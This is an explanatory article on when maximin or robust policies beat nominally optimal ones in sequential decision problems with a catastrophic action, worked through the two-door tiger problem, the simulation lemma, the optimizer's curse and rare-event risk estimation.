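# When to prefer maximin or robust policies to nominally optimal ones in problems with a catastrophic action

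## What are nominal, Bayesian and maximin policies?

In sequential decision theory, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation an agent can face. The agent may be a robot, a program that orders stock for a warehouse, or a doctor managing a course of treatment. The agent usually estimates a model of its environment from data, then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under that model. The estimated model is called the nominal model, and the resulting policy is the nominal policy.

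Estimates are usually slightly wrong, and the resulting loss is usually small. The loss can be large when the problem contains a catastrophic action, meaning one that can incur a loss far larger than the gains available from the other actions. Statisticians, operations researchers and computer scientists have developed two main alternatives for an agent that doubts its model. A Bayesian policy does best on average over the possible models, weighted by their probability. A maximin policy has the best worst case over a set of possible models. Maximin is the strictest of the robust policies, which aim to do acceptably over a range of models.

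### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from four parts:

- the states s, which are the situations the world can be in;
- the actions a open to the agent;
- the transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
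- the rewards R(s, a), the immediate reward the agent can expect for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. In an MDP the agent also knows exactly which state it is in, though it may be very unsure what its action will do.

An agent receives rewards over many steps and needs to combine them into a single total, usually the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this sum is also the expected total reward for an agent whose run has a 1 − γ chance of ending at every step.

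The simplest policy is a table, π(s), with one action for each state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) starts from a broader definition, in which the choice of action can be random and can depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far. If the agent knows the model, it gains nothing from memory or randomness, because some table is already optimal. If the agent is unsure of the model, both can help.

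The value V(π, M) of policy π in model M is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent follows π and M is true.

### Hidden states and beliefs

Often the agent cannot see the state. To a robot in an office building, two corridors may look alike, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corner for a junction. The partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by adding observations o and the probability O(s′, a, o) of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

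In place of the state, the agent now carries a belief: a probability b(s) for each hidden state, given what it has seen and done. One might think the single most likely state would do. Kaelbling and colleagues reject that, because an agent that is lost should sometimes stop and look for a landmark, and it can only work this out if it keeps track of how lost it is. After each step the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

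b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The new probability of each state is the probability that the action led to it, multiplied by the probability of the new observation in that state, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all states add up to 1.

Their example is a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look the same. A move east works 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent west. The agent starts by assigning a probability of one third to each non-goal square. It moves east and does not see the goal, so the probabilities become 10% for the first square, 45% for the second and 45% for the fourth. It moves east again and still does not see the goal, which raises the probability of the fourth square to about 74%, so the agent has learned a good deal about its position from not seeing the goal twice.

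A correct belief contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the present state, so a policy for a POMDP can map beliefs to actions. The reward for an action is then the average of R(s, a) weighted by the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that this looks strange, because the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. They reply that the agent computes its belief from a correct model, so the believed probabilities are the true ones. This argument is sound, but it doesn't apply when the model is wrong.

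### The three objectives

The agent now has to choose a policy without being sure of M. The three approaches maximise different quantities and require different inputs from the agent.

| Policy | The agent chooses π to maximise | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | V(π, M̂) | one estimated model M̂ |
| Bayesian | Σ w(M) V(π, M), summed over the possible models | a probability w(M) for each model |
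| Maximin | the minimum of V(π, M) over the models M in U | a set U of possible models |

For the nominal policy, M̂ typically comes from counting. If action a in state s led to s′ in 30 of 100 recorded cases, the estimated probability is 0.3. Grand-Clément worries that, because value depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, a policy that does well under the estimate may do badly under a model quite close to it.

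The set U, called the uncertainty set, is one answer to that worry. It might contain every model whose transition probabilities all lie within some distance ε of the estimates, with a smaller ε wherever the data are plentiful. The lowest value that a policy reaches anywhere in U is its worst-case value, and the maximin policy is the one whose worst-case value is highest. Grand-Clément describes the problem as a game in which the agent first commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the model from U that hurts it most. The adversary picks once, and the model stays fixed for the whole run. (Finding the policy can be easy or very hard, depending on the shape of U.)

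The Bayesian policy needs weights w, a distribution over models, instead of a set. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two things the weights can mean. They may be the agent's own opinion about which model is likely, or they may describe a real process that draws the model at random. An agent that knows the real process can calculate how well a policy will actually do on average. If the weights are an opinion, the calculated average is only as accurate as that opinion. The weights w are also different from the belief b, which is a distribution over hidden states within one model, and an agent can need both.

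A small example from Grand-Clément shows how the three policies differ. From a start state, the agent takes action 1 or action 2 and moves to either a good state, with reward 1, or a bad state, with reward 0. It then returns to the start and chooses again, forever. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability p, and action 2 with probability 1 − p. The only possible models are p = 1 and p = 0, so one action always leads to the good state and the other never does.

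Suppose, for illustration, that the discount factor is 0.9, the nominal model is p = 1, and the Bayesian agent gives that model a weight of 80%. These numbers are not Grand-Clément's.

The nominal policy, written as a plain table, takes action 1 every time. If p is 0, the agent ends up in the bad state forever, because the table doesn't take past observations into account. The Bayesian agent also begins with action 1, because that action is more likely to be right, but its policy has memory, so after one visit to the bad state it knows that p = 0 and takes action 2 from then on. The maximin agent tosses a coin for its first action and, like the Bayesian agent, acts correctly after that. The expected totals are as follows.

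| Policy | If p = 1 | If p = 0 | Average at 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 4.74 | 0 | 3.79 |
| Bayesian | 4.74 | 3.84 | 4.56 |
| Maximin | 4.29 | 4.29 | 4.29 |

The Bayesian policy does best on average, and the maximin policy has the best worst case. The gap between them is small here because the first mistake forfeits only one reward and reveals the true model. Learning the true model this way is much less useful to an agent whose first mistake loses a hundred times what it could have gained.

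The maximin and Bayesian policies are more closely related than the table of objectives suggests. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) showed that under fairly weak conditions a minimax solution is also a Bayes solution for the "least favorable" weights. (Wald counts losses where later authors count rewards, so his minimax is their maximin.) Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this result to a finite set of MDPs with known rewards and a fixed number of steps, where the agent can guarantee itself exactly as much reward as a Bayesian agent could earn under the worst possible weights.

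In the example, the worst weights are 50/50. Under those weights both first actions are equally good on average, so a Bayesian agent loses nothing by always starting with action 1. But a policy that does so has a worst case of 3.84, well short of 4.29. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the general point that for any fixed weights some policy without coin tosses is optimal, but it is only a best reply to those weights and does not solve the maximin problem. So it is fair to describe a maximin agent as a Bayesian with very pessimistic weights, though the weights alone may not determine what it does.

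### Bad luck and wrong models

A lot of confusion about maximin comes from conflating two meanings of "worst case". An agent that knows the probabilities exactly can still be unlucky, which is risk. An agent can also have the probabilities wrong, which is model uncertainty. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) calls these inherent uncertainty and parameter uncertainty, and defines a separate worst-case criterion for each. Under the criterion for inherent uncertainty, a policy is judged by the worst course of events that could happen under it. Under the criterion for parameter uncertainty, it is judged by its average outcome under the worst model in the uncertainty set.

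García and Fernández show the effect of the first criterion with an example from Matthias Heger (1994). One policy earns 311 + 2γ on average and another earns 310 + 2γ, but the first can earn as little as 44 + 2γ, while the second never earns less than its average. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the first policy because its average is one point higher, whereas an agent that maximises its worst-case reward takes the second, as most people probably would.

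But a maximin agent in the sense of the three objectives chooses the first policy in Heger's example, as the nominal agent does. The probabilities are known, so the uncertainty set holds a single model, and the minimum over that set is the average return under that model. Maximin over models protects an agent against errors in its probabilities, but not against bad luck when they are correct. An agent that wants protection from bad luck has to change the objective in some other way, for instance by giving extra weight to bad outcomes.

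The rule that textbooks call Wald's maximin rule belongs with the first criterion. It ranks each action by its worst single outcome, and probabilities play no part. Take a bet that pays 10 with probability q and loses 1 otherwise, where refusing pays 0. The textbook rule refuses the bet whatever q may be, because −1 is worse than 0. Maximin over models gives an answer that depends on what the agent knows about q:

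- If q is known to be 0.9, the bet is worth 8.9, and the agent accepts.
- If q could be anything from 0.6 to 0.95, the worst model makes the bet worth 5.6, and the agent still accepts.
- If q could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst model makes the loss certain, the bet is worth −1, and the agent refuses.

The two rules agree only in the last case. Maximin over models becomes as severe as the textbook rule when the uncertainty set is wide enough to include a model in which the worst outcome is certain, which means that much of the criticism of "maximin" is really about very wide sets.

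The textbook rule is also narrower than the one Wald proposed. In one of his examples, a factory must accept or reject a batch of goods after inspecting a sample. The share of defective units in the batch is unknown, and chance determines which units turn up in the sample. For each possible share, Wald adds the expected loss from a wrong decision to the expected cost of inspection, averaging both over the chance in sampling. He then finds the share that makes the total worst. So Wald's minimax also averages over chance and takes the worst case over models. He thought it a reasonable solution, in general, when the probabilities of the models do not exist or the experimenter does not know them. It is harder to say when it is reasonable if one action is catastrophic, and the answer depends partly on whether the agent has a safe alternative.

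### The two-door problem

One small example, which Kaelbling and colleagues call the tiger problem, can illustrate most of the argument. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open a door or first listen for the tiger. Listening carries a small penalty and can indicate the wrong door.

The version used from here on, the two-door problem, keeps their numbers. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door at the start, and it stays where it is. At each step the agent does one of the following:

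- It opens the door with the tiger, for a reward of −100, and the episode ends.
- It opens the other door, for a reward of +10, and the episode ends.
- It listens, for a reward of −1, and hears the tiger on the left or on the right. The sensor is right 85% of the time, each reading is a fresh draw, and the agent may listen as often as it likes.
- It walks away, for a reward of 0, and the episode ends.

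Rewards simply add up, without discounting.

Two of these rules differ from the original problem. In the original, the agent continues after opening a door, with the tiger placed again at random behind one of the two doors. The agent also cannot walk away, so it must either open a door or keep listening at a penalty. Ending the episode when a door is opened makes the loss final, as catastrophic losses tend to be. Walking away gives the agent a safe fallback, which is an available action whose worst outcome is known and acceptable.

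The tiger problem has the structure of an older class of problems. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) studied problems in which, at every stage, one can either stop and take a definite action or pay to continue sampling, with a penalty for acting wrongly. In the tiger problem, opening a door or walking away is stopping, and listening is sampling.

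The problem involves both kinds of ignorance. The tiger's location is a hidden state, which the agent tracks with a belief that starts at 50/50. The sensor's 85% accuracy is part of the model, and an agent that estimated it from a few dozen trials could easily be off by several percentage points. The nominal agent plans as though 85% were exact. The Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a range of accuracies, and the maximin agent picks a range and plans for the accuracy in it that would hurt its policy most.

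## Why can a policy fitted to an estimated model lose so much through one action?

### The break-even probability

In the two-door problem, opening a door gains 10 or loses 100, and walking away is worth 0. More generally, suppose that an action gains g if it goes well and loses L if it ends in catastrophe, and that the safe fallback is worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe is q, the action is worth on average

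(1 − q)g − qL = g − q(g + L)

This is positive only when q is below g/(g + L), the break-even probability. For the doors, that probability is 10/110, or about 9%. An agent that has listened once still faces a 15% chance that the tiger is behind the door it would open, so it should not open that door yet.

The larger the loss, the lower the break-even probability. With g = 1 and L = 10,000, it is 1 in 10,001, and the agent has to know q to about that precision. Any error in q is multiplied by g + L, so an error that is small by most standards can make a bad action look good. If the agent estimates q as 0 when it is really 1 in 1,000, it will value the action at +1 when the action is actually worth about −9.

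The agent may misjudge q because its belief about a hidden state is wrong. But even an agent that sees the state perfectly has to estimate q from data, and rare catastrophes provide little data.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose g = 1, L = 10,000 and the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The agent estimates this chance as the fraction of 500 trials that ended in catastrophe. The probability that none did is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. In that case the estimate is 0, the nominal policy takes the action, and each use loses about 9 on average. In the other 39% of cases, at least one trial ended in catastrophe, so the estimate is at least 1 in 500 and the nominal policy stays with the fallback. The nominal policy therefore chooses wrongly more often than not, even with a sample that many people would consider large.

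The agent may also take a long time to notice that its estimate is wrong. On average it collects 999 gains of 1 before the first catastrophe, which loses it 10,000. Even if it then corrects its estimate and stops, it ends up on average about 9,000 worse off than if it had never taken the action.

Surgeons have the same problem with a new operation that has not yet harmed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule: if n is above 30 and none of the n patients has suffered the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability q is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the probability that all n patients avoid the event, (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small and falls to 5% when qn is about 3. If q were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no events in n patients would be less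 than 5%.

The table applies the rule to the example.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on q (3/n) | Value of the action at that limit | Chance of such a record if q is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | −59 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | −29 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | −9 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 0 | practically none |

The agent would need about 30,000 trials without a catastrophe to bring the upper limit on the action's catastrophe probability down to break-even. If the trials are real rather than simulated and the true chance is 1 in 1,000, 30,000 trials would cause about 30 catastrophes, for a total loss of 300,000. Requiring 30,000 clean trials would also rule out some actions that are worth taking. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, ten times better than break-even, about a quarter of runs of that length would still include at least one catastrophe.

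An upper limit can mislead an agent that treats it as a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits to be conservative in later decisions may backfire. It recommends using the full posterior distribution instead, meaning the agent's probabilities for all values of q given the data. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several of these limits compounds the pessimism, as it would for a plan with ten risky steps.

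A Bayesian agent uses the full posterior, and in the example it would usually avoid the nominal agent's mistake. If it starts by treating all values of q as equally likely, then after 500 clean trials it puts the chance of catastrophe at about 1 in 500 and refuses. It accepts only after about 10,000 clean trials. With another common prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, it accepts after about 5,000. Both priors are supposed to express ignorance, so with 7,000 clean trials the decision depends on the choice of prior, which the data can't determine.

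### From errors in the model to errors in value

In an MDP the agent estimates many probabilities, and the errors can add up over a long run. The simulation lemma limits how far they can throw off the value of a policy. The version in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) compares the value of one fixed policy in two models, which can be the true model M and the estimate M̂. Let ε_R be the largest error in any reward. For each state and action, add up the absolute errors in the probabilities of the next state, and let ε_P be the largest such sum. Then

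|V(π, M̂) − V(π, M)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_P R_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here R_max is the largest reward, assuming the smallest is 0. If rewards run from −L to g, g + L replaces R_max, because adding a constant to every reward changes both values by the same amount.

The second term matters most for rare catastrophes. At each step, the two models assign at most ε_P/2 of the probability to different next states. For example, if the estimate moves a probability of 0.001 from one outcome to another, two entries are wrong by 0.001 each, so ε_P is 0.002. Landing in the wrong state changes the value of the future by at most R_max/(1 − γ), the whole range of possible values. The same error can recur at every later step, which adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ). *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon and notes that the loss from errors in the transition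 model grows with its square.

If the estimated model assigns a probability of 0.001 to the wrong outcomes and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.09 at γ = 0.9 and 9.9 at γ = 0.99. If one outcome instead has a reward of −10,000, the same error raises these bounds to about 900 and 99,000.

Suppose that every policy's value in the estimated model M̂ is within Δ of its value in the true model M. The nominal policy is at least as good as any other in M̂, but in M it can be worse than the best policy by as much as 2Δ if its estimated value is Δ too high and the best policy's is Δ too low.

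These results give only a ceiling on the loss, often a very high one. Lobel (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, shows that the usual bounds become vacuous at large discount factors. With γ = 0.999, rewards between 0 and 1 and a misplaced probability of 0.001, the formula allows an error of 999, although no policy can be worth more than 1,000. Lobel attributes this looseness to how the usual proofs handle compounding errors. Once the two models have sent the agent to different states, it makes little sense to keep adding error for further disagreement. Counting at most one divergence per run lowers the bound in this example to about 500.

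Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, gives a version of the bound that averages the errors over only the states and actions the policy reaches. Talvitie also remarks that bounds of this type are too conservative, because they count the maximum loss for every wrongly predicted state, even if its reward is about right. So a large L makes a large loss possible, but whether it happens depends on where the errors are and which actions the agent chooses.

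### Why maximising picks out underestimated dangers

An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value tends to take actions whose value it has overestimated, because its choice depends on the errors in its estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average.

In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates of their values are independent and normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a decision maker who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. With ten options, the expected shortfall is 1.54.

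Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that the average disappointment from choosing the option with the highest estimate can never be negative, where disappointment is the estimate minus the true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is at most as high. Its disappointment is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages 0.

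The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler originally reported an average disappointment of 0.22 for this case, but their 2007 correction raises it to 0.54. Positive correlation between the estimates also weakens the effect, because a shared error shifts all the estimates together without favouring any option.

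In an MDP the curse can distort decisions made several steps earlier. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a start state A. Going right ends the episode with reward 0, and going left leads to a state B with many actions, whose rewards have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Left is the worse choice, but an agent that has tried each action in B only a few times will probably have seen some good results. If it has tried ten actions once each, the best of them will look worth about 1.44 on average, so the agent goes left.

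The agent with 500 trials suffers from the same curse. Its estimate of the risky action's value is +1 in 61% of cases and −19 or lower in the rest. The estimate is unbiased, because these values average to the true value of −9, but the agent takes the action only when the estimate is +1. More options make this worse. If the agent has ten such actions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and its own 500 trials, the probability that at least one shows no catastrophe in its trials is about 99.99%. A nominal agent will then almost certainly find a dangerous action that looks safe and prefer it to the fallback.

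*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) stresses that even if a model is highly accurate on its training data, optimisation can systematically exploit the errors that remain. Forecasts can also be inflated for other reasons. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested planners with learned world models, and every planner's predicted return exceeded its actual return by between 2 and 2.6. The paper attributes this to the method of fitting the value function, which is optimistic by design. It found no evidence that a planner using gradients exploited the model more than one that merely sampled plans.

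### Two constructed examples

*Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a small MDP to show that a nominal policy can fail in a model close to its own. The agent chooses once between two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability p, which is above one half, and otherwise to a bad state. The second leads to each state with probability one half. The agent then stays in that state until the episode ends, for a total reward of +1 in the good state or −1 in the bad one. The expected total reward is 2p − 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so the nominal policy always takes the first.

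Now let p = 0.55, and suppose the true chance of the good state is 0.45. The first action is then worth −0.10. An agent that chooses between the actions at random gets −0.05, so the nominal policy does worse than random. The closer p is to one half, the smaller the error needed to make the nominal policy worse than random.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks. A tiny error can reverse the ranking of the two actions, but the agent then loses only a tiny amount, because the rewards are small and it decides only once. The result also depends on the second action's probabilities staying fixed. The uncertainty set that Dong and colleagues define would let an adversary shift them by as much as the first action's, and always taking the first action would then still have the better worst case. So the nominal policy fails here only if the agent knows one action's odds much better than the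 other's, which is often true when one action is a safe fallback.

A long horizon makes the loss larger. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) starts with a choice between going right and going left. Going right gives an immediate reward of 1. Going left leads along a path of k states to a single reward at the end, worth 1.01 after discounting. In the nominal model the agent never leaves the path, so left is better by 0.01. In a near-identical model, each of the k − 1 moves along the path succeeds with probability 0.99, and otherwise the agent gets stuck in a state with no reward. Going left is now worth 1.01 × 0.99^(k−1), which is 0.37 for k = 100 and less than 0.01 for k = 500, while going right is still worth 1.

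Here the agent gives up almost everything for a nominal advantage of 1%, because it ignored a 1% error that recurs at every step. Going right would have lost it at most 0.01 in either model. Li and colleagues attribute the fragility to sparse rewards, since everything depends on one reward at the end. That reward must also be enormous to offset the discounting, about 34,000 if γ = 0.9 and k = 100, so the reward range in the simulation lemma is large too.

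Neither example contains a catastrophic action, and in Li and colleagues' version the agent only misses a gain. A large penalty for leaving the path would add one. If that penalty had a present value of 100, going left with k = 100 would be worth about −63, since the agent leaves the path 63% of the time.

### Errors that do little harm

Many prediction errors have no effect on what the agent does. In *Goal-Aware Prediction*, Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020) consider an agent that predicts the cost of each available plan and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. They prove that the chosen plan's true cost will be within ε of the best plan's if the error about the best plan is less than ε and the errors about much worse plans are small enough. Specifically, if a plan costs more than the best one by some amount greater than ε, the error about it must be less than that amount minus ε.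 The agent can therefore tolerate larger errors about worse plans.

They tested this with an agent that moves to a goal on a plane and chooses among 100 random action sequences. They sorted the sequences by true cost, added noise to the predictions for one tenth of them at a time, and ran 500 trials for each setting. Noise on the best sequences sharply reduced the agent's success rate, while noise on the worst made almost no difference unless it was very large.

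Actions that rarely end in catastrophe are harder to rule out than actions that often do. With g = 1 and L = 10,000, an action that ends in catastrophe half the time is worth about −5,000, and no agent with even a few dozen trials will mistake it for a good one. An action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is worth about −9, only slightly less than the fallback. If the data contain no catastrophes from that action, the agent will overestimate its value by about 10, which is enough to make the agent choose it. A nominal policy is therefore most at risk from actions whose catastrophes are rare enough to be missing from the data but more frequent than the break-even probability.

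### When the model itself may be wrong

An agent does not have to rely on counting. It might have a theory of how the catastrophe would come about, and calculate from it that the chance is 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that one should not take such a figure at face value. It is the chance of catastrophe on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound, and the argument might contain a mistake. The full probability is

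P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in a million, which is a thousand times the calculated figure and makes up nearly all of the total risk.

Error rates in other fields offer a rough check on the guess of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be less prone to error, but physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo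 nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven began operating, a group of physicists put the chance that it would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, far more than the estimated risk itself. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a real gap. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year,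 so the flaw had not hidden a larger danger.

One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the probability as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated probability is extremely small, almost any other value is higher. They concede that the point matters little for ordinary probabilities. For example, the possibility of a mistake might change a calculated chance of 10% to 10.001%.

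A more worrying objection is that the argument seems to forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel. This answer is persuasive for pencils but less helpful in real cases, where someone has to decide whether a proposed mechanism is plausible and then estimate the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues call that chance the hardest part of the formula to estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. When the calculated risk is that small, it hardly matters, and the decision depends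 entirely on how much one trusts the safety argument.

For the agent with g = 1 and L = 10,000, this can determine whether it should act. Suppose the chance of catastrophe under its model is 1 in a billion, far below the break-even probability. If the model has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, and the catastrophe would then have a 2% chance, the full probability is about 1 in 5,000. That is twice the break-even probability, so the agent should not take the action. More precise calculations with the same model won't help, because the 1 in a billion contributes almost nothing to the total. A second, independent line of evidence would help. If it also supported the action and had a 1% chance of being wrong, both would have to be wrong for the 2% chance to apply, and the risk from error would drop to 2 in a million.

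## Why does accurate belief tracking matter most when one action is catastrophic?

An agent that cannot see the state has to work out the chance of catastrophe from its belief, and that chance changes with every observation. In the two-door problem, it is the probability that the tiger is behind the door the agent is about to open. The agent calculates this probability from the reports it has heard and its model of the sensor. If the model is wrong, the result will be wrong too, and the agent cannot detect the error from the calculation alone.

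### When to stop listening

Because the tiger doesn't move, the agent can update its beliefs with a simple form of Bayes' rule. After each report, the agent multiplies the probability of each location by the chance of hearing that report if the tiger is there, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

This is easier to follow in odds. Let p be the sensor's accuracy. A report of "left" multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by p/(1 − p), which is about 5.7 when p is 0.85, and a report of "right" divides them by the same number. Opposite reports cancel, so the belief depends only on the lead d, meaning how many more reports the agent has heard for one side than for the other. Write x for (1 − p)/p. If the agent opens the door on the side with fewer reports, the chance that it meets the tiger is

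q = x^d / (1 + x^d)

A lead of two already brings q down to 3%, below the break-even probability of 9%, but more listening may still raise the expected reward. The average number of listens is the average distance the lead moves towards the truth before the agent stops, divided by the average distance it moves per listen. Each report moves the lead one step towards the truth with probability p and one step away with probability 1 − p, so the average per listen is 2p − 1. When the agent stops, the lead is d in the right direction with probability 1 − q and d in the wrong direction with probability q, so the average total is d(1 − 2q). The average number of listens is therefore d(1 − 2q)/(2p − 1), and the expected reward of the rule "open at a lead of d" is 10 − 110q minus that number.

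| Lead at which the agent opens | Chance of the wrong door | Average listens | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.0 | −7.50 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.7 | +3.99 |
| 3 | 0.55% | 4.2 | +5.16 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 5.7 | +4.19 |

The nominal agent, which takes the 85% as exact, opens at a lead of three.

### A sensor that is worse than the agent thinks

Now suppose the sensor is right only 70% of the time. The agent still opens a door at a lead of three and is still 99.5% sure that it has picked the right one, when it should be 92.7% sure. It meets the tiger 7.3% of the time, and it listens more, 6.4 times on average, because the reports contradict each other more often. The rule is now worth −4.43 instead of +5.16. About 7.4 of the difference comes from meeting the tiger more often and 2.2 from the extra listening.

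Limiting how much risk of finding the tiger the agent may accept would not help much here. With a 1% limit, for example, the agent could still open the door, because it believes the risk is 0.55%.

| True accuracy | Chance of the wrong door | Value of opening at a lead of three | Value of the best policy for that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.14% | +6.11 | +6.22 (lead of two) |
| 85% | 0.55% | +5.16 | +5.16 (lead of three) |
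| 80% | 1.5% | +3.46 | +3.46 (lead of three) |
| 75% | 3.6% | +0.50 | +0.85 (lead of four) |
| 70% | 7.3% | −4.43 | 0 (walk away) |

Underestimating and overestimating a sensor's accuracy have very different consequences. An agent that underestimates it by five points loses 0.11 because it listens slightly longer than necessary, while one that overestimates it by fifteen points loses 4.43.

The belief error does so much harm because the loss is so large. If the loss from the tiger were 10 instead of 100, the best rule would be to open at a lead of two with either sensor, for a value of 6.71 at 85% accuracy and 3.45 at 70%. An agent that mistook the 70% sensor for an 85% one would earn less than it expected, but it could not have done better by knowing the true accuracy. With a loss of 100, the same mistake makes it play a game that it should have refused.

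The agent could in principle detect that its assumed sensor accuracy is wrong from how often reports agree. Two successive reports agree 74.5% of the time if the sensor is 85% accurate, and 58% of the time if it is 70% accurate. But an agent that treats the accuracy as fixed ignores this evidence, since contradictory reports cancel in its belief. Even an agent that tracks agreement receives too few reports in a single episode to determine which accuracy is correct.

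The agent's belief can also be wrong even when it has the sensor's accuracy right. Suppose the sensor is correct in 85% of episodes, but repeats any mistake for the rest of the episode, as a microphone picking up an echo might. The agent then hears three identical reports every time and concludes that it is 99.5% sure, although the second and third reports add no information. It meets the tiger 15% of the time, and the rule's expected value is −9.5. Testing the sensor once per episode would miss the problem, because the measured accuracy would still be 85%.

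### How belief errors turn into lost reward

The standard measure of the distance between two beliefs is total variation, the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of states. With two states, it is just the difference in the probability of either one. Changing one belief into another at distance e means moving e of probability between states, and each bit of probability that moves changes the action's expected reward by at most the gap between its best and worst reward. So if b̂ is the agent's belief and b is the correct one,

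|Σₛ b̂(s) R(s, a) − Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)| ≤ e × (maxₛ R(s, a) − minₛ R(s, a))

At a lead of three with the 70% sensor, the agent puts the chance of the tiger at 0.55% when it should be 7.30%, so e is 0.0675. The gap for opening a door is 110, so the agent overvalues that action by 0.0675 × 110, or 7.4. With the same belief error, it would overvalue the action by 1.35 if the penalty for finding the tiger were 10, and by about 676 if the penalty were 10,000. Listening has a reward of −1 and walking away has a reward of 0 wherever the tiger is, so no belief error changes their immediate reward.

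A tracker with a low average error may therefore still be dangerous. Suppose the average belief error over 200 steps is 0.001. If the error is the same at every step, it can change the expected reward of opening a door by at most 0.11. But the tracker might be perfect at 199 steps and off by 0.2 at the other. If the agent opens a door at that step, the expected reward can be off by 22.

The errors are also unlikely to be random. The agent opens a door when its belief makes the door look safe, so it tends to act when that belief is overconfident. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that the agent is selecting when to act instead of which option to take.

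### How much sensor error a policy can take

Many researchers protect a policy by planning against a whole set of sensor models. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, instead start with a finished policy and a tolerable loss of value. They then compute the largest deviation δ such that the policy stays within that loss even if every observation probability is off by as much as δ in the worst possible way.

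Their method applies to policies with finite memory, such as the lead-of-three rule, which only needs to store a lead between −3 and +3. A larger δ gives an adversary more sensor models to choose from, so the worst-case value never rises as δ grows. They can therefore find the largest tolerable δ by repeatedly halving an interval, with one worst-case calculation at each step.

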